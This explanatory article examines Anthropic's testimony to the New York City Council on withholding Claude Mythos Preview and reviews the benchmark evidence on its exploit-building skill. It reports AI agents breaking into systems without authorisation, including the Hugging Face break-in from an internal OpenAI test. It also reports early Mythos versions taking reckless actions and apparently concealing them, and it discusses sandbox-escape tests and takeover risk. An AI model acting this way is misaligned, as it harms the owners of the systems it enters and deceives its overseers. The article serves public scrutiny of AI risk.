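# Anthropic's testimony to the New York City Council on withholding Claude Mythos Preview

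## What did Anthropic tell the New York City Council?

On 5 October 2026, Logan Graham told the New York City Council that Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model could exploit vulnerabilities in software. Graham leads the Anthropic group that tests models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic, an American company that develops the Claude family of AI models, had announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to organisations it picked.

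RuntimeWire, which reported that statement, is a news aggregator and a weak source for exact quotes, so it is safer to rely on the substance of Graham's remark than on its exact wording. The primary record is public. *NYC Council hearing transcripts*, a collection run by the New York civic-technology group BetaNYC, includes a transcript of the whole day with a timestamp for every speaker's turn. It also links to the Council's own video, which BetaNYC tells users to check before they quote anyone.

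The substance of the testimony fits a position that Anthropic had held for some time and Graham had already stated in public. In July, Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards* that Graham had warned that AI models could hack systems, blackmail users and attempt to improve themselves. Graham wanted safety standards for the whole industry. Revell also linked models' new ability to hack devices and steal money to the launch of Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations Mythos Preview for defensive security work. At the Council, though, Graham was answering to elected officials on a panel with competitors, and a former Anthropic researcher also testified that day.

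### What "withheld" means

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general availability, which would have let any customer who signed up use it. The model has instead had restricted access since the day Anthropic announced it, so people outside the company have been able to work with it since April. Under restricted access, the developer chooses which organisations get the model and sets terms that limit what they may do with it. The decision that Graham described was about who gets the model, and it assumes that the organisations Anthropic chose will behave better than the average person who would sign up.

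Graham's reason depends on the difference between a vulnerability and an exploit, which people outside computer security tend to confuse. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that could let someone make it do what its owner does not allow. An exploit is a working method of using that flaw, and many flaws are never exploited. Suppose a house has a back window whose latch doesn't catch properly. The latch is the vulnerability. Anyone who tries the window will notice it, and a friendly neighbour will tell the owner. A burglar still has to reach the window, open it without waking anyone and fit through the frame, and a method that does all of this is the exploit.

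Graham's stated reason for withholding Mythos Preview was that the model could turn software flaws into working break-ins. This is a stronger claim than saying that it is good at finding flaws, and it needs stronger evidence. A program that can only find flaws gives maintainers (the people who look after a piece of software) a list of repairs to make. Attackers can use the same list, but turning a flaw into a working break-in has usually taken a skilled person a lot of time, which has protected a lot of badly maintained software.

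How alarming the claim is also depends on which vulnerabilities the model can exploit. Many known vulnerabilities already have a fix, and the people at risk are those who have not installed it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers do not know about. They have had zero days to fix it, so even a user who installs every update has no protection. The word "vulnerabilities" covers both kinds, and Graham's statement alone does not establish how far Mythos Preview could go with either. That information would usually be in the system card, the developer's published report on a model's abilities, risks and safety tests.

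### The witness

Graham's group is the Frontier Red Team. In security work, a red team attacks a system with the owner's permission to find out what a real attacker could do. "Frontier" refers to the most advanced models. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes the team's job as testing such models for their capabilities and risks.

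The other three companies on the panel sent policy staff. OpenAI sent Morgan Dwyer, its head of policy development and operations, and Google sent Alice Friend, a global director of technology policy. Meta sent Shane Cahill, whom *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) lists as director of AI policy and legislation. Judging by their titles, Graham was the only company witness whose job is to test models.

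The statement about Mythos Preview is more credible because it came from Graham, whose team does the measuring. But Graham is also an Anthropic employee, and the company was then heading toward a stock-market listing. A company in that position may benefit if people believe its product is so powerful that access has to be limited. That motive doesn't make the claim false, but it means the case for restricting the model has to rest more on test results and what outsiders have seen the model do than on Graham's standing.

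### The hearing

The Council held the hearing, titled "Oversight - Examining the Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence", at City Hall. It sat as a Committee of the Whole, with all 51 members forming one committee. The Council had not done this since 2022, according to Stan (2026) in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*. Speaker Julie Menin chaired the session with Council Member Carmen De La Rosa, and members had ten AI bills before them. The session started at 11 a.m. and ran for just over ten hours. BetaNYC counts 106 speakers and 830 turns, so Graham's remarks on one model were a small part of the hearing.

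The city billed the event as the first of its kind in the nation and the world, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*. That claim has to be read narrowly, because a US Senate subcommittee had already questioned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the risks of AI in May 2023. But it is unusual for a city legislature to call in the leading AI companies together.

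The hearing was partly a response to federal inaction. ABC News' *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes states and cities looking for ways to regulate AI while Congress did little. President Trump had dismissed fears about the technology as a "hoax", and in late September he signed an agreement that set out voluntary steps for the companies and largely left them to police themselves. The more immediate prompt, and the one most relevant to Graham's testimony, was a string of incidents that Chen says preceded the hearing, in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into computer systems without authorisation. The victims included several federal agencies, so council members needed little persuading that a model could hack.

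Meta committed to attending before Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which agreed to appear only after Menin's office warned them that subpoenas could follow, according to the Bloomberg account in The Straits Times. That account does not describe a refusal, so it is less clear whether Anthropic had earlier turned down an invitation outright. Agreeing to testify only after the subpoena warning is slightly at odds with Graham's call in July for common safety standards.

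The Council subpoenaed SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX, after the company failed to answer requests to appear. SpaceXAI responded to the subpoena, but a spokesperson for Menin told Chen that the company would probably not send anyone. Nobody came, so the Council did not hear how one of the large American developers decides what to release. Menin plans to take the matter to court, Stan reports.

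City officials also testified. Menin's office had announced witnesses from the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the Office of Technology and Innovation and the Office of Emergency Management, along with CJ Dixon, the head of the city's cyber command. An official in Dixon's job needs to know whether the city can patch its own systems before somebody uses a model like this to attack them.

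### The former researchers

Three former AI laboratory employees gave the Council much more pessimistic testimony than the companies did. Jacob Coxon, formerly of OpenAI and Anthropic, came voluntarily and in person. He had resigned from Anthropic in September with a series of social media posts that drew worldwide attention. Within days, Altman, Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, all said they agreed that AI development needed to slow down, according to ABC News. Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI and now head of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, testified remotely, as did Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind. Both were under subpoena but not necessarily reluctant, as Turner had confirmed beforehand that he planned to take part.

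Coxon told members that "it is more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs" if development continues on its current path, and that the result could be human extinction. He also said that AI now writes most of the code at these companies and that staff no longer check it very carefully. This second charge matters more for judging a decision like the one on Mythos Preview because, if he is right, the care Anthropic takes over who receives a model may not extend to how it builds one. However, Coxon was speaking about the laboratories in general, and the press accounts of his testimony do not connect the charge to Mythos Preview.

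Kokotajlo said that the laboratories are poor at noticing when an AI system has aims its developers did not intend, and are getting worse. His example was a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents responsible had reached the open internet during an internal OpenAI test, and Kokotajlo said that OpenAI took days to find out. The restricted access that Graham described would not prevent a case like this, because it controls which customers can use a model and does not stop the model from causing damage while its developer is testing it.

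Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three. He also told the Council that while at Google he had tried to stop the company's deal with the Pentagon, and had sent Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, 25 pages of contract terms and oversight measures. By his account, Google signed the deal while senior policy staff were still reviewing what he had sent. This is one former employee's account of another company and isn't direct evidence about Anthropic, but it gave Council members a reason to ask who inside a company can delay a release and whether anyone can overrule them.

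BKReader's *AI Could ‘End in Human Extinction’* quotes Kokotajlo as saying that the country should not let its own companies risk people's lives, even if China might later do the same. He was rejecting the usual argument against holding back, which is that a competitor, often a Chinese one, will go ahead anyway.

### The request for a number

Menin asked each company representative to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario", but none of them did. Dwyer replied for OpenAI that she didn't know, and that it didn't matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1%, 10% or 20%, because no such level was acceptable. In her view, OpenAI should not train a model without an extremely strong case that people can keep it under control. Menin called the answer "flippant at best". Cahill said he did not have Meta's precise framework for quantifying risk in front of him, which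 Menin found "troubling at best", according to BKReader.

Graham could not give a number for the worst case either. Stan reports that this was true of staff from all four companies, including Anthropic, though the published exchanges come only from OpenAI and Meta.

Menin's irritation is understandable. These companies say they weigh catastrophic risk when they decide what to build and release, so it is fair to ask what estimates they use. Dwyer's reply has some ethical force, since a 1% chance of disaster would be intolerable in almost any other industry, but it explains little about how a company makes decisions. A developer that would refuse to proceed at 1% still needs a way to tell that the risk is lower. The critics did offer odds, but Turner's one in three and Coxon's "more likely than not" are personal judgements, and there are no past human extinctions to check them against.

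Jumaane Williams, the city's Public Advocate, an elected watchdog over city government, asked the four companies which guardrail they would fight hardest if lawmakers put it in place, and why. His reasoning, according to the press release from the NYC Public Advocate (2026), was that lawmakers should aim for the level the companies most want to avoid. In his prepared statement, Williams also argued for "limiting exposure until it has been shown to be safe", citing the social harms of smartphones and social media as a warning. Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview somewhat resembles that principle, except that Anthropic chose the limits itself, while Williams wanted government to help set them.

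Graham's claim about Mythos Preview is easier to check than anyone's estimate of the odds of catastrophe, because a tester can run the model against real software under controlled conditions and count how often it breaks in.

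## How strong is the evidence that Mythos Preview could exploit software flaws?

Anthropic published its own test results on 7 April 2026, the day it announced the model, and outsiders added theirs over the next two months. Together, these results are strong evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at building exploits than any model on general sale that spring. They are weaker evidence that it was unusually good at finding flaws, and they do not settle whether it could break into a network that people were actively defending.

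### Anthropic's April tests

The most quoted figure comes from a test on Firefox, Mozilla's web browser. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's strongest model before Mythos Preview, had found flaws in Firefox 147 that Mozilla fixed in version 148. Anthropic then had its models try to turn those flaws into working exploits against the old version. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Another 29 times, Mythos Preview gained some control over the program without completing the exploit.

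Carlini and colleagues reported Mythos Preview's 181 successes without saying how many attempts it had made. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published the same day, lists 250 attempts. Mythos Preview therefore succeeded in about 72% of its attempts, and Opus 4.6 in roughly 1% at most.

Mythos Preview succeeded in most runs, but almost all of its 181 successes used the same two Firefox flaws, whichever flaw it had started from, because it picked out the ones that were easiest to exploit. Anthropic then repeated the test without those two flaws, and Mythos Preview still beat the company's earlier models. Overall, it exploited four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably. An attacker needs only one way in, so this is still a dangerous skill, but it is narrower than the figure of 181 suggests.

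The test version of Firefox also lacked the outer layers that a real browser uses to contain a break-in, so a success there would not by itself have given anyone control of a user's computer. Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had, in at least one other case, written a browser exploit that got past such layers, but in April they published nothing that would let outsiders confirm this.

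*The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a hostile blog post by flyingpenguin, argues that these conditions make the number the press seized on less impressive. It also mocks the 250 runs as no more than ordinary bug-hunting software completes in a millisecond. The point about presentation is fair, since readers had to open a long system card to learn what the 181 meant. The comparison with bug-hunting software is unfair, because such software feeds altered input to a program to see whether it crashes, whereas each of Anthropic's 250 runs was an attempt to build a complete exploit.

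Anthropic's other main test used fully patched software. The company ran each model once on roughly 7,000 entry points (places where a tester can feed data into a program) in about a thousand open-source projects. It graded each run by the worst failure the model caused, on a five-step scale from a basic crash to complete control over what the program does. The Anthropic models Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each reached the third step once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached the top step on ten targets.

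Ten successes in 7,000 is a rate of one in 700, which would be of little use to an attacker who wanted to break into one particular program. It would be more useful to an attacker willing to break into any program, because a model can work through thousands of targets. The targets had every available update, so their users could have done nothing to protect themselves. The Firefox test cannot show this, because anyone who had installed version 148 was already safe from the flaws in the test.

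Carlini and colleagues also described Anthropic engineers with no formal security training who set the model to work overnight and found a working exploit in the morning. This is an anecdote, and they did not say how often such attempts failed. But it bears directly on Graham's reason for restricting access. If people without formal security training can get a working exploit overnight, badly maintained software is no longer protected by the shortage of skilled attackers.

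Anthropic says it did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to exploit software flaws, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. Outsiders can't check this without seeing how Anthropic trained the model, and the word "explicitly" doesn't rule out coding exercises that happen to teach much the same skills. The account is still plausible, because repairing a flaw and exploiting it both start with understanding how the program goes wrong. If this is right, developers can't prevent the ability just by leaving hacking out of the training, and any company with a good enough coding model should expect that model to be able to exploit flaws too.

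Anthropic relied on its own tests partly because the standard ones had become too easy. It used 35 challenges from Cybench, a public set of security challenges, and Mythos Preview solved every one in all ten tries. A perfect score can show that a model is good but not how much better it is than another model, and this later caused a good deal of confusion.

The system card also reports results from outside testers whom Anthropic did not name. They found that an early version of the model could complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours, which no other leading model had done. However, it could not get through a simulated industrial network, and it could not find any new way out of a properly configured and fully patched sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running untrusted programs. The sandbox result is some evidence that ordinary good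 security practice still worked against the early version, though the testers expected the model to do better with a larger computing budget.

### Exploit-building and the May results

In May, Anthropic wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) that Mythos Preview could find complex vulnerabilities, but that what "concerned us most" was its ability to turn them into the components of an exploit and combine those into a complete attack. Anthropic gave this ability as one of the main reasons for releasing the model only to selected organisations.

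The explanation makes sense given what earlier models could do. In March, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. In the company's internal tests, the model almost never managed to build an exploit without help. Such a model is more useful to a maintainer than to an attacker, who still needs someone to build the exploit.

Cheng and colleagues could also draw on two new benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for comparing models) that academic researchers had built since April, both hard enough to show differences between the leading models. ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, uses 41 flaws, all now fixed, in the engine that runs web-page code in Chrome and many other programs. Mythos Preview reached the highest level, at which an attacker can run any code inside the engine's process,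 on 21 of them. No other model reached that level under the same conditions. The only other model on the public scoreboard to reach it did so on two flaws, with the help of proprietary supporting software.

ExploitBench also addresses a weakness of the Firefox test by leaving the engine's own protective barrier on. Most models could trigger the flaws, but only Mythos Preview could reliably get past the barrier, which it did for more than half of the flaws.

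ExploitGym is broader and gives the models less time. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and three other institutions collected 898 already-fixed flaws from a wide range of open-source projects, the Chrome engine and the core of the Linux operating system. With two hours per task, Mythos Preview built working exploits for 157 of the intended flaws, and Opus 4.6 did so for 15. Including break-ins through other flaws in the same programs, the totals were 226 and 36. Some standard defences were switched off in these runs, so the results reflect how well the models build exploits under favourable conditions.

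Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the benchmark's 898 flaws, but many of the 898 probably can't lead to a full break-in. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that the benchmark's creators privately estimated that 60% to 70% of them could. On that estimate, Mythos Preview exploited a little over a quarter of the exploitable flaws, in two hours each.

Both benchmarks use flaws that are already public, so a model may have read about the answer. Carlini and colleagues had noticed that Mythos Preview sometimes drew on published walkthroughs when it worked on known flaws. An example from Seunghyun Lee, a co-creator of ExploitBench, suggests that memory doesn't fully explain the results. Lee had discussed a plan of attack with the person who wrote an earlier exploit, and they had dropped it as too complex. Mythos Preview carried out that plan, and Lee knew of no public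 information about the technique the plan required.

SCONE-bench, which Anthropic developed with the research programme MATS, tests whether models can steal simulated funds from smart contracts, programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. For the May version, Anthropic used only twelve cases, all of which came to light after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have seen them in training. Mythos Preview exploited all twelve and took $35 million in simulated money, $15 million more than the next model. No other model exploited all twelve, which is more informative than the dollar total because that total depends heavily on one or two rich targets. Twelve cases is still a small sample.

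Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview trials on all three benchmarks, and a company that wants a high score can try harder with its own model than with another company's. This risk is smallest for ExploitBench, because a program does the scoring and the benchmark's creators checked Anthropic's results and transcripts. It is greatest for SCONE-bench, which Anthropic helped design and ran itself.

### The UK government's tests

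The most useful outside check came from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models. The institute set its own tasks and had no product to sell. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* dates the institute's first results to April, the same month as Anthropic's announcement.

The AI Security Institute first tested Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. According to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025. However, each challenge tests one skill in isolation, and a real attack on an organisation can involve dozens of steps across many machines.

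For that reason the institute also uses cyber ranges, or simulated computer networks. One of them, "The Last Ones", represents a company network and takes 32 steps to take over completely. The institute estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish all the steps, in 3 of its 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Opus 4.6 came next with an average of 16.

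A success rate of three in ten somewhat understates the danger, because an attacker needs to succeed only once if nobody notices the failures. However, the institute's simulation had no defenders or defensive software to notice them, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off an alarm in a real company. It also began with access to the network, which a real attacker would have to obtain. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once it had that access, but could not say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

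Some press coverage reported this caveat as a finding. Help Net Security, for example, wrote that the model "can't reliably execute autonomous attacks on hardened networks". The institute had not tested the model on such networks, so in April nobody outside Anthropic and its partners knew whether it could do this.

The model also failed to complete the institute's other range, "Cooling Tower", which imitates an industrial site. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part of the range, so the result is weak evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment, such as that in power stations and waterworks.

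A month later, the AI Security Institute tested a newer checkpoint, a version of the same model from later in its development, on both ranges again. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the newer version completed the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial site in 3 of 10, making it the first model to complete both. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the company network in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, luck could account for part of the gap between the two models on the company network, but it is a less likely explanation for the industrial site result, since no other model had completed that range.

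The figure most people remember from the British tests, 3 out of 10, is for a weaker model than the one used under Project Glasswing. Epoch AI identifies the newer version as the one Anthropic gave its partners in April, so anyone relying on the institute's first report would have underestimated what the partners' model could do.

The institute also tested Mythos Preview on a collection of shorter, self-contained tasks, where it had no room left to improve. It solved all six of the longest tasks, each of which would take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. GPT-5.5 came close to doing the same. On these results the two models look nearly identical, and several commentators drew that conclusion.

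### Mythos Preview against other models

In June, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, combined public results from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a single index. Most of the benchmarks measure exploit-building. Epoch then compared each model's score with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

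Being seven months ahead of trend means that, at the earlier pace of progress, a model this good at building exploits would have appeared around November 2026 instead of April. That is a big jump by the standards of the field, but a much smaller one than some of the coverage in April implied.

The two intervals overlap, so Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain than the central figures suggest. Epoch AI attributes much of the lead to ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SCONE-bench and the British institute's ranges. Anthropic ran the Mythos Preview trials on the first three, which is another reason for caution. But Mythos Preview also leads on the institute's ranges, where Anthropic had no part in the scoring, and all four results are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction.

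Epoch AI also explained why reasonable people had seen no lead for Mythos Preview over GPT-5.5. Some early comparisons used the weaker version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. Others used benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. The newer benchmarks have neither problem and show a clear gap.

Epoch AI was much less sure about flaw-finding. There was no good public benchmark for it, so the group looked at what happened in practice. Across 21 notable organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. Higher spending could explain this increase without a remarkable new model. Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in credits to Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had its own programme. Many organisations suddenly spending far more on looking for flaws would find more of them with almost any competent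 tool.

Mythos Preview's results on curl point towards the more modest reading. Curl is widely used software for transferring data, and its maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems at a more advanced level than the earlier tools had. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws. It could also mean that curl had few flaws left to find, which would make it a poor test of how the models compare.

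Epoch AI does see an advantage in sorting real flaws from imaginary ones. A model that can build exploits can confirm that a suspected flaw is real by building one that works. This reduces the time people spend on false alarms, so better exploit-building makes a model more useful for finding flaws even if it doesn't spot more of them.

### Bruce Schneier's objection

The best-known sceptic was Bruce Schneier, who has written about computer security for decades. In Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), an essay from April, he and David Lie called Anthropic's decision to hold the model back "evidence of seriousness". But they complained that the public had seen a "highlight reel" and could not judge whether the examples were typical. In particular, Anthropic had not disclosed how often the model reported a flaw that wasn't there.

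They were right to ask for that number. If 900 of a thousand reported flaws are imaginary, the model is mostly a burden on the people who have to check them. Anthropic had published a similar-sounding but different figure. Its contractors reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. This shows that the model judged severity well in the reports that reached a reviewer, but not how many of its raw findings were wrong. Anthropic has since released a confirmation rate, but it covers several Claude models together.

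Schneier and Lie also doubted how much of an advance the model was. They cited AISLE, a security company that had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone can use. Epoch AI describes the same work more narrowly, as showing that small models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. A flaw is easier to recognise once somebody has announced that it exists. AISLE's result suggests that the examples were within reach of other models, but it doesn't show that those models would have found the flaws first.

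By June, Schneier was blunter in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026). He complained that the press had made it "common wisdom" that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and said this was "just not true." He also thought something was odd about Anthropic's figures, and called its refusal to release details a big problem.

Schneier's objection is about finding flaws, but Graham told the Council that Anthropic had withheld the model because it could exploit them. Even if other models find flaws just as well, that doesn't contradict the reason Anthropic gave in May. Several benchmarks and a government institute provide evidence that Mythos Preview leads in building exploits, and Schneier does not dispute those results in either of his pieces. His June piece appeared three days before Epoch AI's analysis, but ExploitBench, ExploitGym and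 the institute's second report were already public.

Anthropic encouraged the confusion between finding flaws and exploiting them. When it announced the model, it claimed a leap in both skills, and its most striking examples were very old flaws that everyone else had missed. In their April essay, Schneier and Lie credited Mythos with both steps, writing that it had turned flaws "it found" in Firefox into 181 usable attacks, but Opus 4.6 had found those flaws. That detail would have helped their case, since it shows that an older public model could find them.

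Schneier's doubt about an advance in flaw-finding is reasonable, but his flat denial goes further than the evidence. Epoch AI concluded that the size of the advance is unclear, not that there was none. Anthropic's own test on 7,000 entry points also counts against the denial. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes on the two lowest steps of the scale, more than twice as many as either older model. Each model had one run at each entry point, which partly addresses the problem of extra spending, though one run may cost more than another. However, a crash is not always a security flaw, and the test is private, so Schneier could fairly say that he is again being asked to trust Anthropic.

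The April essay also argues that models do best on software that resembles what they learned from, such as popular browsers and the Linux operating system. This affects nearly all of the evidence here, including the strong part, because most of the tests use those programs. Medical devices, industrial controllers and the in-house systems of small banks are different, and there are hardly any public results for them. Schneier and Lie expected Mythos Preview, working on its own, to do worse on such systems. They worried more about an attacker who already knew one of these fields well and could use the model to work faster.

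### What outsiders could not check in April

Anthropic claimed in April that Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser. This was hard to check because more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, and publishing the details would have let attackers use them before the maintainers could act. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that this made some of their claims difficult to verify.

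Carlini and colleagues instead published cryptographic fingerprints of fifteen documents. A fingerprint is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Nobody can reconstruct the file from the string or later produce a different file that matches it. Once Anthropic releases a document, anyone can confirm that the company already had it in April. Until then, the fingerprint proves very little because, as Carlini and colleagues themselves pointed out, the file could be empty.

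Anthropic promised to replace each fingerprint with a link to the document once the disclosure process for that flaw was over, and no later than 135 days after reporting the flaw to the people responsible for the software. For flaws reported by the day of the announcement, the deadline was 20 August at the latest. On 17 July the post still showed fingerprints and no documents, but the deadline had not yet passed for flaws reported after 4 March. It is unconfirmed whether Anthropic has replaced the fingerprints since then.

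Anthropic has released details of other flaws. On 22 May it opened a public ledger with a fingerprint for each finding it has reported or plans to report. Garrity (2026) reports in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, an analysis for the security company VulnCheck, that the ledger was then not updated until about the start of September.

By 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries, many of which did not yet name the affected project. On Anthropic's (2026) dashboard, an entry starts as only a fingerprint and a date, and the project's name appears only when the disclosure window closes. VulnCheck's critical review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counts all the entries as "made public", which is too generous to Anthropic. Maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had disclosed to them, so there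 is still good reason to withhold many of the details.

Readers can't easily use the ledger to trace the fifteen documents from April either. It uses a longer type of fingerprint, so a search for the April fingerprints would find nothing even if the ledger lists the same flaws.

A complete ledger would also mostly help settle whether Mythos Preview can find flaws. When a window closes, Anthropic names the affected project and the type of flaw. Outsiders can then confirm that the flaw was real, but not that Mythos Preview could have used it to break in. Several of the fifteen April documents are exploits, including two for web browsers, and releasing those would better support what Graham told the Council by a wide margin.

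## Why did Anthropic restrict the model, and did any rule require it?

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview mainly because of the harm the model could do to other people's software. The company's own safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), did not require the restriction. The RSP is a voluntary set of commitments on catastrophic risk and has no threshold for cyberattacks, so Anthropic could apparently have put the model on general sale in April without violating the policy.

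### From training to announcement

Anthropic's first concern was the safety of its own internal systems. Early in training, it saw signs that Mythos Preview would be very capable in general. According to the system card, this worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour review before giving an early version to staff for wide use. The review examined the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend, to get some assurance that the model would not damage those systems while working on them.

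The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* calls the review an important detail that others overlooked. In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described it as potentially the most important decision point, because a badly misaligned model could do fatal damage before any customer used it.

The model passed its review, and internal use began on 24 February 2026. The review lasted only a day and did not catch everything. In rare cases, early versions took reckless steps to finish a difficult task and then seemed to hide what they had done. Late in testing, Anthropic also discovered oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating what its models could do.

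Anthropic restricted customers' access because of the cybersecurity tests, in which the model exploited zero-days on its own. In the card, Anthropic argues that the skills that help a defender find and fix flaws also help an attacker, so wide availability could speed up attacks.

The card gives no date for the decision and does not name the people who made it. Under the RSP, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, have the final say on deployments that follow from a risk assessment. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, was presumably one of the people who decided. Anthropic wrote on 7 April that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks, so the first of them must have received it in March. That doesn't date the decision against general availability, since a company can give partners early access to a product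 it plans to sell to everyone.

Anthropic wrote that it had withheld the model "largely" because of its cybersecurity skills, so there may have been other reasons. One appears to be that the safeguards for a general release were not ready. For the partners, Anthropic uses automated monitors that flag suspicious requests but don't block them, because a defender may have a good reason to build an exploit. In future models for general release, it plans to block clearly malicious requests and most requests for exploits, but the card describes those safeguards as still in development.

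### What the policy covers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February, the same day that internal use of Mythos Preview began. It sets out four thresholds at which a model would call for stronger precautions:

- The model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons.
- It could significantly help expert-backed teams to create new ones, with the potential for far more damage than COVID-19.
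- It has enough access and independence that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- It could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams, above all in AI itself.

Hacking is not one of the four thresholds. A cyberattack could matter under the third if the model carried it out as sabotage, but a customer's use of the model to rob a bank would not meet any of them.

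The policy mostly requires analysis and publication. Anthropic has to publish a Risk Report on its models every three to six months, along with a plan for improving its safety work. When it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those in the last report, it has to publish a discussion of how the new model changes the report's analysis. Anthropic also promises to maintain its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse.

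Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* were stricter on paper. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level. As late as version 2.2, the policy allowed Anthropic to deploy a model only if the model was well short of the thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. Anthropic dropped that approach, arguing that a careful company that pauses alone may let less careful ones set the pace. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

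Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* says the RSP structured Anthropic's decisions on the model through safety levels, but the February rewrite had dropped those levels as thresholds. Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the system card that the decision against general availability "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". The rules before February would probably not have required it either, since the thresholds in the policy's change log concern weapons and the automation of AI research.

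Version 3.0 still contains promises to delay a model, but they apply only to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Even then, Anthropic must delay only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Anthropic would have struggled to show that, because OpenAI was close behind.

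Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was not "highly capable" in this sense, though it held that view with less confidence than for any earlier model. Its own index of test scores had been rising between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it placed the start of the acceleration, and most of that range is above a doubling. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the gains to advances by human researchers, but admitted that this was the evidence it could least substantiate in public. Staff also reported that the model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall rate of progress would take roughly ten times that uplift, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. That calculation is debatable, and the policy's only promises to delay depend on it.

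### Low catastrophic risk and a restricted model

In the same system card, Anthropic judged that catastrophic risks "remain low" and that the model was too dangerous to sell to everyone. These judgements are compatible because the RSP uses "catastrophic" to mean the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems. A wave of computer break-ins at hospitals and small businesses would be terrible but would fall well short of that definition.

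The low rating also covers only the dangers that the policy lists. Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible, and the risk from new ones as low even if it had released the model to everyone. It rated the risk from misalignment as very low but higher than before. The policy did not call for a similar rating of the risk of customers using the model to hack. thezvi thought the overall rating left out an obvious danger, because a general release would have led to catastrophe through cyberattacks alone.

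California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and Anthropic's framework does cover cyber offence. According to the system card, its definition of catastrophic risk includes incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, a much lower threshold than the RSP's. The White House estimated that NotPetya, malware that spread around the world in 2017, caused about $10 billion in damage, well above the $1 billion threshold.

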